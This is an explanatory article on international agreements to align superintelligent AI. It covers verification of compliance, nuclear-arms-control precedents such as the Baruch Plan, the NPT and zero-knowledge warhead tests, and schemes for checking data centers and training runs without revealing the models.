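# International agreements on aligning superintelligent AI: verification and shared benefit

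## What an agreement on aligning superintelligence has to settle

An international agreement on aligning superintelligence would be a deal between states about the goals of AI systems far more capable than people, and about how each state could check whether the others were complying. The detailed proposals so far come from researchers rather than governments. They start from the fact that very few parties could build such a system, but it would affect everyone.

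Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country in AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The gap in finished models looks smaller, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. Any agreement probably has to begin with these two governments, which held a summit in 2026. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the loss of control over a superintelligent system as a public cost that threatens both the developer and its rival. It would also threaten Peru and Kenya, which can neither build nor inspect such a system.

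### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful intellectual work that humans do. Neither term has a settled definition, and the proposals define them differently. This makes a treaty harder to draft, because the definition determines which projects it covers.

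Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals, and stay within the limits, that its makers intended. Those goals could be anyone's, so a system that faithfully helped one government dominate all the others would count as aligned. The intended goals, values and limits make up the alignment target, which developers often write down in a document called a "model spec" or a constitution.

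A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Producing them takes computing power, or compute, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations. The usual unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million of these units. Here, "technology holder" means a state or company that can build frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day.

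### Three questions

A proposal has to specify which technical details the holders may withhold. They will want to protect their weights and training methods, since a rival who obtained either could skip much of the work. But Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the security risk of working with a rival on AI safety depends on the area of research, so a holder might share some findings and withhold others.

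A proposal also has to say what the parties verify and who verifies it. Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping the agreement. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes a developer checking a system it fully controls from a foreign verifier checking a system that another party runs. The foreign verifier has to rely on whatever signals that party sends. The verifier could be a rival's intelligence service, a team of visiting inspectors or an international body, and the choice matters a good deal to the state under inspection.

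An agreement also has to settle whom the AI must benefit. It might write the interests of other countries into the alignment target, so that the system itself gives them weight. Or it might offer benefit sharing, which gives those countries a portion of the income, services, computing capacity or know-how that comes from the technology. These two promises are easy to confuse, but one can be kept without the other. For example, a country could collect a yearly payment from an AI project whose systems give no weight to its people's interests.

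### What an agreement can regulate

States can make rules about whether anyone builds a superintelligent system, how developers build it, or what goals they give it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would stop developers from building one, on the ground that alignment research is too immature to rely on. Rules on method would let developers build a system if they meet conditions on the data they use, the size of the model, and the tests it must pass before release. Rules on goals would specify which goals the system must have and require evidence that the finished model has them.

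Strictly speaking, an agreement is about alignment only if it sets rules on the goals of AI systems. If development is halted, there is no system to align. A developer could follow every rule on data and model size and still train a system to favor the developer's government, or one whose goals nobody had worked out. The distinction is less clear in practice because safety tests can probe a model's goals, but a treaty can require those tests without specifying what goals the system should have.

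Halts and rules on method are also easier to check, because building superintelligence with today's techniques takes huge numbers of chips, which sit in buildings and draw power. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for catching data centers and training runs that break agreed limits, from satellite images to location trackers in chips. Rules on method are harder to check than halts, since the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and satellite images don't show which they are doing. Even so, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

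This advantage may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, more actors will be able to break an agreement and enforcement will get harder.

A model's goals can't be counted. Harack and colleagues leave out agreements solely about beliefs or intentions because these produce no evidence another state could observe. A model's goals are somewhat more accessible than a president's, since engineers can run the model on thousands of test cases and examine its internals, but they can't test every situation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safe behavior of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states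 that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in the worst case.

These results concern universal procedures and worst cases, so they don't rule out gathering strong evidence about a particular model. Arms control has never offered certainty either. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified in 1988 that "absolute, 100 percent verification" does not exist and that the treaty he was defending would work without it. The harder problem for a treaty on goals is that the evidence lies inside the system its owner most wants to protect.

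A halt only postpones this, because most proposals to limit AI expect the limits to end at some point, and the parties then have to agree that building has become safe. Finke finds that a good condition for loosening the limits should be unambiguous and track the real level of risk, but that these two requirements generally conflict because progress in safety research is so hard to measure. Older treaties are little help, since none of the agreements Finke looked at, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specified criteria that would end the treaty entirely once the parties had met them.

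### Transparency against security

Arms races cost both sides money, so rivals should gain by agreeing to stop, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors in everywhere. But those inspectors would see more than they need to check compliance.

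In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and another watches it. Their transparency requirement is that the watching state have a high enough chance of detecting a violation that cheating isn't worthwhile. But a higher chance of detection requires more inspection, and what the watching state learns from it improves its prospects in a conflict. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the deal. The security requirement is that inspection stay below that level. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. When inspection reveals nothing useful, the states in the model always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

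Their cases fit this fairly well. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the inspections would have shown how his guards protected him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed "anytime anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, but both sides balked at what these would expose. Negotiators then devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. The treaty followed in 1987. Three settings are a small sample,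 and the two authors chose them, but the documents show officials in several governments weighing this tradeoff.

An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off applies to AI. Northland has a secret training method and Southland does not. Northland would gain 10 from an undetected violation and lose 15 from a detected one, so it should expect to lose by cheating once the chance of detection passes 40%. The agreement is worth 6 to Southland. If what its inspectors learn about the method is worth more than that, Southland does better to leave the agreement and build its own system.

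| What Southland's inspectors may do | Chance of catching an oversized training run | Chance of catching a forbidden goal | Value of what they learn about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch by satellite | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Count chips and meter power on site | 60% | 10% | 2 |
| Read the training code | 95% | 70% | 18 |

If the two states only want to limit the size of training runs, counting chips on site is sufficient because it detects enough violations and reveals little. If they want to govern the AI's goals, Southland has to read the code, and then it learns so much that it has no reason to stay in the agreement. A check that works like the missile sensor would solve this problem, and some methods of checking compute already aim to reveal only whether a state is complying.

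Harack and colleagues expect a person walking through a data center to see the layout, hardware and cabling, but very little that is sensitive. Training code is more sensitive. Having a neutral third party do the inspection would solve this problem in principle, but Coe and Vaynman note that both sides must trust the monitor to be impartial and to keep its findings from their adversary. In Iraq, the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams.

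### When a rival is ahead

Suppose a government is convinced that a rival will deploy superintelligence within two years, and fears what the rival will do with it. The government can accept this, coerce the rival, or try to agree on terms before deployment.

Most countries would let a rival build superintelligence because they would have no alternative. Great powers sometimes accept a rival's advances too. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb. Acquiescing avoids a fight but lets the rival decide both which safety precautions to take and what to align the superintelligence to.

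Coercion ranges from sanctions to sabotage to military strikes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges and delayed Iran's uranium enrichment but did not end it. Such measures can do little more than delay a determined opponent, and each step invites retaliation. Harack and colleagues list preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, because a state that sees a rival about to gain a large lead may prefer to fight before that happens.

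An agreement made before deployment would set the tests a system must pass and how its owner may use it. Its weakness is that it has to bind a rival even after the rival has deployed its system and may be strong enough to ignore everyone else.

One reason a state in the lead might accept limits is fear for itself. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause, and assume from expert surveys that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and call the harm from losing control C. In a crude version of the calculation, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C to a state that is certain to win the race, which is negative once C passes about 5.7. A government that thinks seriously about extinction could easily put C higher than that.

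The full model also includes the size of the lead, the value of winning and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If both states think the catastrophe would be bad enough, they pause on their own. If they think it would be less bad and they are nearly level, both race. Between these cases, each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but is afraid of pausing alone, and this is where verification could change the outcome. The model also has a worse case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard keeps going. These results depend on how governments perceive the risk, and the model assumes that a pause is perfectly safe.

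A second motive for an agreement is insurance against losing. The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence, because a guaranteed 20% of future power is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of all of it. The promises have to be made before either country wins, and they become less appealing as the likely winner becomes obvious. A country whose rival owns 5% of the chips, for example, may feel it needs little insurance.

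The countries leading in AI depend on other countries, too. Harack and colleagues point out that one Dutch firm, ASML, is the only supplier of the lithography machines used to make cutting-edge chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the manufacture of those chips. Some countries that build no frontier AI therefore have something to bargain with.

Finally, a leading state can slow down alone for only so long before a rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works through a scenario in which a follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. If both stop, each lowers its risk and neither gains on the other. Monitoring has to deter a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by a party that is breaking the agreement. The pause can hold as long as that monitoring costs no more than either side gains from the deal.

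But both sides' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up faster each month. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being sustainable at month 18.9, and by month 24 the follower's catch-up time falls to 5.7 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so the dates are only illustrative. They are probably too late, because Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and not the secrets that inspectors might take home.

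## Nuclear agreements: shared benefits and secret designs

Governments have tried once before to share the benefits of a dangerous technology while keeping its most dangerous part secret. Since 1970, countries that gave up nuclear weapons have had a treaty right to peaceful nuclear technology, while the countries with the weapons have kept the designs secret. The arrangement has lasted long enough to judge which governments kept their promises. It has also led engineers to find ways to check a machine without looking inside it.

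### The plans of 1946

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs, and its State Department asked a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer how the world could control them. In their answer, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants said they thought inspection would fail if countries mined uranium and ran reactors themselves and only promised to do so peacefully, because inspectors would have to work out what each mine and reactor was really for. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the dangerous activities instead. This would make "not the motive but the operation" illegal, so anyone else caught carrying out these activities would be breaking the rules, whatever their excuse.

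The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, the refineries, the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that enrich uranium. It would also do research on atomic explosives, since it could recognize a new danger only if it knew more than anyone else. Countries and companies could run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power, using fuel leased from the Authority. States never created an operator like this, though they later set up jointly owned ones for less dangerous technologies, such as the satellite consortium Intelsat.

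The plan's offer to the rest of the world depended on the Authority "denaturing" the leased fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is technically impossible, although people at the time believed it would work.

Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States would have given up its secrets in stages. It would first tell the other delegations some theory, mostly about peaceful uses, and almost none of the practical know-how. Once the Authority existed, the Americans would tell it everything they knew about each field as it began work there, starting with raw materials. Research on weapons could come last. The report left negotiators to set the timetable for handing over bombs and factories, but noted that if the plan broke down partway, the factories would still be on American soil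 and the United States would be ahead.

They also set a minimum for disclosure. The other delegations had to understand the field well enough to see that the Americans had withheld nothing relevant. Any state proposing rules for a technology that only it understands would have trouble meeting this standard.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, kept much of this and made it tougher. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and would have barred permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

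### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later, the Soviet Union answered with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the bomb, then destroy existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The Americans found this plan as unacceptable as the Soviets found Baruch's, because the United States would have had to disarm before anyone had shown that the controls worked.

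The Soviets objected in large part to the order of the plan's steps. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium deposits, which would have shown the Americans what the Soviet Union had while the United States kept making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have collected the information and then walked away, losing little. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism. He said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and the plan asked them to show both before the game began.

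Inspection also carried a military risk, because a map of Soviet nuclear sites would have shown the United States what to target, and several American generals favored preventive war in those years. Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff applies almost exactly here, since enough access to reassure American leaders would probably have looked like a mortal threat to Soviet leaders.

A fairer sequence might not have changed the outcome. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, revised the Soviet position line by line. They added a call for international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans attacked the Soviet proposals for leaving it out. But Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain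 Stalin would never have given it up. In December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from being adopted.

American support was shallow as well. Zaidi and Dafoe find that many officials expected their monopoly to last for years, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Officials who expected a long lead had little reason to bargain it away. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

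Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved the plan, because the two powers' interests diverged so much. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agreement states did reach was more modest and left ownership with them. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these five to pass nuclear weapons to others, and Article II forbids the other parties to make or acquire them. Three other articles contain the rest of the bargain.

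Article III requires only the countries without weapons to accept safeguards, as vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes. Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares its material, and inspectors compare the records with what they can weigh and measure. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. They look for losses on the scale of a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might need, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

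Article IV recognizes every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Suppliers have interpreted this commitment more cautiously since 1974, when India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters then formed a group to restrict sales, above all of equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. As a result, a country that complies with the treaty can usually buy a power plant and its fuel, but will find it much harder to buy the means of making the fuel.

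Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party to negotiate in good faith toward an early end to the nuclear arms race and toward nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or warhead limit and assigns no inspectors to check compliance.

Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers did not keep this promise, and they have a good case. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* points out that, for the first time since 1972, no agreement limits the American and Russian arsenals. The nuclear powers can reply that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but Washington and Moscow made the largest cuts alone or with each other, and the other parties could not make them keep cutting.

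The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. Disarmament was part of the dispute, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under safeguards. Many governments also wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's violations of its safeguards agreement. Even so, the attacks may make other states more reluctant to show inspectors their most valuable sites.

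Despite this, the treaty has held. No state has left since North Korea in 2003, as Uppsala University (2026) notes, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared by the 1970s. Alliances and the cost of a bomb program explain some of that. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* also points to a benefit that countries without nuclear weapons give one another, since each is safer when its neighbors don't have them either. That benefit doesn't depend on the nuclear-armed countries keeping their word, which may be why the treaty has survived their failure to do so. An AI agreement with a clause as vague as Article VI would probably leave other countries with the same grievance and just as little leverage.

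### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the treaty, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear material and found the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large weapons program at undeclared locations, some of them at Tuwaitha, the research center the inspectors were visiting.

The inspectors' job was to confirm that all the material Iraq had declared was there, and it was. They had no routine way of looking for material it had not declared. Part of the program used calutrons, huge magnetic separators that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few people were watching for a technology that old. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site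 while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can sign on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. The state then has to report much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and fuel research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of enriched uranium can expose work that the state has denied. To protect its secrets, the state may cover equipment or steer inspectors around it, as long as they can still check what they came to check.

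The Protocol greatly improved the odds of finding a hidden program, but states can refuse it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times as relations with the West worsened. Under an AI agreement, too, even perfect monitoring of the chips a country reports would not reveal the ones it hides.

### Centrifuges in a black box

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and bombs usually use about 90%. A centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward, and an enrichment plant links thousands of these machines. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so their owners guard the designs closely.

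They have still found a way to supply it, which the industry calls a "black box". The supplier builds and installs sealed centrifuges, and the host runs the plant but may not open or study the machines. The French company Orano enriches uranium this way at its Georges Besse II plant. The centrifuges come from a firm that Orano owns jointly with Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, but Orano has no access to the technology inside.

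Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without seeing inside its centrifuges, because uranium is conserved. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235. The operator declares 100 kg of fuel at 4.5%, which accounts for 4.5 kg of the uranium-235. The other 2.61 kg should be in the 900 kg of waste, which makes the waste 0.29% uranium-235. If the inspectors measure 0.20% instead, the waste holds only 1.8 kg and 0.81 kg is missing. The missing uranium-235 from about thirty such batches would add up to a significant quantity. For these checks, the inspectors need scales, samples and occasional inspections of the pipework.

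A black box protects the design but does not control how the host uses the machine. Without learning how the centrifuges work, a government that expelled the inspectors could run its reactor fuel back through them until the uranium was fit for a bomb. Most of the separation work needed for a bomb is already done by the time uranium reaches 4.5% enrichment. The design can also leak from the supplier. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor in the Urenco project, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

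### Matching a warhead without seeing it

Disarmament treaties have mostly counted missiles and bombers, which are easy to see. If states agreed to dismantle warheads, an inspector would need to know that the object entering the dismantling hall was a real warhead. But a measurement good enough to prove this would also reveal how to build the warhead.

Engineers first tried putting a computer between the warhead and the inspector to take the measurements and display only "valid" or "invalid". Neither side could fully trust it, because the host might have rigged it to approve fakes, or the inspector might have rigged it to record secrets.

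In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, compares the warhead test to laying a photograph over a negative, which produces a flat gray if the two match.

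In the test, neutrons pass through the warhead and strike a row of detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, and a droplet hit by a neutron can swell into a lasting bubble. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons and leave fewer bubbles, so the counts form a picture of the design. To hide the design, the host privately exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, giving each one a "preload" of exactly as many bubbles as the genuine warhead would keep from forming.

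This example uses three detectors and invented counts. The two sides have agreed that a genuine warhead should produce 1,200 bubbles in each detector, the number that would form if nothing stood in the way.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload, known only to the host | 800 | 550 | 300 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 400 | 650 | 900 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,200** | **1,200** | **1,200** |
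| Added by a fake with a lighter part in front of A | 600 | 650 | 900 |
| **Total the inspector sees** | **1,400** | **1,200** | **1,200** |

The genuine warhead produces three identical totals that the inspector could have predicted before the test, so she learns nothing about the design. The fake produces 200 extra bubbles at A. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, or 35 bubbles here. An excess of 200 is nearly six times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

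The random variation in the counts doesn't leak information either. Counts like these follow a Poisson distribution, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, with a spread that depends only on the expected total. So the sum of two counts that average 800 and 400 varies exactly as much as the sum of two that average 300 and 900.

A dishonest host could still prepare a preload to suit the fake, with 600 bubbles at A instead of 800. To prevent this, the host has to supply one set of detectors for each object, and the inspector assigns the sets at random. One of the objects is a reference warhead she already has reason to trust, perhaps because she picked it from a deployed missile herself. With one reference and one fake, the fake's preload ends up behind the real warhead half the time. The count at A is then 1,000 for the real warhead and 1,400 for the fake.

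*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives a general limit on a cheating host's chance of escaping detection. With *n* objects and a probability β that a mismatched object passes anyway, that chance is at most 1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*). For ten objects and β = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 + 0.09, or 19%. If the two sides repeat the whole test and each round is independent, it falls to about 4% after two rounds and under 1% after three. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves a pattern in the counts.

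The same paper reports a physical demonstration at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The team used arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes under a hood in place of warheads, with seven preloaded detectors behind them. They combined ten exposures of each arrangement to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The genuine arrangement gave a flat result, within the expected noise. The test easily detected a reversed pattern, an extra steel cube, and a missing steel cube. Replacing a single steel cube with an aluminum one was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3% of the time, so Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for changes that small.

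This shows that the physics works on metal cubes, from one angle and at one neutron energy. The team used no uranium or plutonium. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulates a related method that uses slower neutrons to compare the fissile part of a weapon with an authenticated template. It leaves open how much small differences between real warheads would matter. Both methods rely on the reference object being genuine. If the host passes off a fake as the reference, every matching fake will pass too.

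### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear safeguards work because uranium and plutonium are scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. Stolen material leaves a shortfall in the accounts, but copying a model's weights does not, because the original stays in place. Pakistan also needed years of engineering to use the designs Khan stole, whereas a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly distinguishes algorithms and data, which are easy to copy, from computing hardware, which states can count and control. This makes chips the closest AI equivalent to fissile material.

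Benefits and dangers are also harder to separate in AI. Reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% cannot make a bomb until someone enriches it further, and inspectors can measure its enrichment. A superintelligent system that designs medicines could use much the same abilities to design weapons, and no one has a way to measure whether part of such a system is safe to export.

Zaidi and Dafoe observe that further nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful. The leader in AI therefore gives up more by accepting a limit than a leading nuclear power does. Private companies also do most AI development, so a government would have to bind them as well as itself.

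The warhead test has only a limited counterpart in AI. Cryptographic and hardware checks may be able to show that the model running in a data center is identical to one that inspectors tested earlier, without revealing its weights. This would stop a developer from secretly swapping models after the test, but it would not establish the model's goals. An inspector can trust a reference warhead because it came off a missile that its owner was relying on. To check an AI's goals the same way, she would need a reference model that both sides already knew to have the agreed goals, and nobody has one. The Scientific Advisory Board also judges current methods of examining a model's inner workings inadequate for proving its goals to another party.

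## Checking data centers without seeing the models

Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to search for hidden chips as well as check the declared ones, as the IAEA learned to do with nuclear material after Iraq hid a weapons program from it. A chip also looks the same whatever it is computing, which is a problem nuclear inspectors don't have. To learn what the declared chips have been doing, inspectors would need evidence from inside the data center, and its owner would want them to get it without seeing the model.

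*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for checking data centers without seeing the models. The scheme covers rules about models, data and code in projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. It leaves out smaller projects because checking those would require more precise measurements and more intrusion into ordinary computers.

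### Four statements to check

The scheme adapts a framework the IAEA uses. It breaks compliance into four statements, and if all four are true, a state cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

| Statement | Main way to check it |
|---|---|
| The state has reported accurately what its AI chips did | Rerun samples of the reported work |
| The reported work follows the rules | Test the models, data and code |
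| The reported clusters did no other large jobs | Compare the reported work with the chips' total capacity |
| The state has no unreported clusters | Track chips from the factory and search for hidden sites |

A government that means to cheat will do it where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports but only 30% of hidden clusters, the government would hide a cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught. Small violations of two statements could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each statement below the overall limit.

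These checks can establish that a developer followed a rule, but not that the rule makes anyone safer. They could also help verify promises to share. If a technology holder promises other countries access to its best model, inspectors could confirm that the model answering those countries' requests is the one the holder named, and that it outperforms the holder's other models.

### Six layers of evidence

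Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. One is the AI chip. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of every job. Some chips also offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run private safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

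Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the most detailed view, but they are also the least trustworthy source. Manufacturers designed them for ordinary commercial security, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar features. A flaw in a finished chip is often impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Two more layers use separate devices. Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips, and sensors such as power meters record the chips' physical activity. Engineers can add both to existing data centers and design them purely for security. But because these devices sit outside the chips, inspectors have to infer what a chip did, which leaves a margin of error.

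The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They need little new technology, so states could start using them quickly. The developers' papers list 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, which suggests that a large violation would have many witnesses. It is hard to predict how many of them would talk. These layers will also weaken as AI takes over engineering work, because projects will have fewer staff who could report a violation.

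Countries without the technology have few spies in a position to detect violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a country might trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, since each has a strong incentive to do so. This works for catching a rival's cheating, but less well for a violation that both powers would rather overlook.

Any one layer could in principle check all four statements, but each has a serious weakness. Combining layers helps because their weaknesses differ. If three layers each catch a violation 60% of the time and fail independently, all three will miss it 6.4% of the time. In practice they won't be fully independent, since a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. But a flaw in a chip doesn't disable a power meter, and anyone who tampered with either would probably need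 help from people who might report it.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose Northland, the invented country with the secret training method, trains a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days, and Southland sends the inspectors. The numbers here are also invented, except for the hardware speeds.

Northland reports where the cluster is and how many chips it has. During training, its developer saves the weights 1,000 times, or about every two and a half hours, along with the code and the data used since the last save. It sends the inspectors only a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. Southland therefore can't read the files but would notice if Northland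 altered them. Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggest using several formulas at once in case someone finds a flaw in one.

The developer also has to show that it started from random weights and used the training data in random order, which rules out many kinds of forged record. The ordering rule doesn't fit reinforcement learning, in which a model generates some of its own training data during training. Inspectors would need other checks for that part of the run.

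Taps on the network record only random samples of the traffic, because a connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Traffic between individual chips is about ten times faster and passes through proprietary connectors, which manufacturers would have to redesign before a tap could be fitted. Both governments examine the taps' design, take a random few apart, and keep the rest off the internet. Analyzing the samples is the hard part, and Baker and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to use them to show that a cluster ran only the declared code.

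The inspectors also compare the computing time the chips could have supplied with the time Northland reports using. In 100 days, 20,000 chips can supply 48 million chip-hours. If Northland's reported jobs use 47 million, the inspectors ask about the other million. This resembles the uranium balance at an enrichment plant, but computing is harder to measure than uranium. A chip may use anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity depending on the job, and a power meter doesn't directly show how much useful work the chip did. If the inspectors' estimate is uncertain by 5%, 1,000 chips could have run unreported jobs for the whole 100 days.

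After the run, the inspectors pick 30 of the 1,000 intervals between saves. The developer brings the files for those intervals to a data center that both sides trust. Computers there check that the files match the hashes, then repeat the training in each interval and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. The weights won't match exactly, because AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation. In the few experiments so far, these differences were small compared with those caused by a false report.

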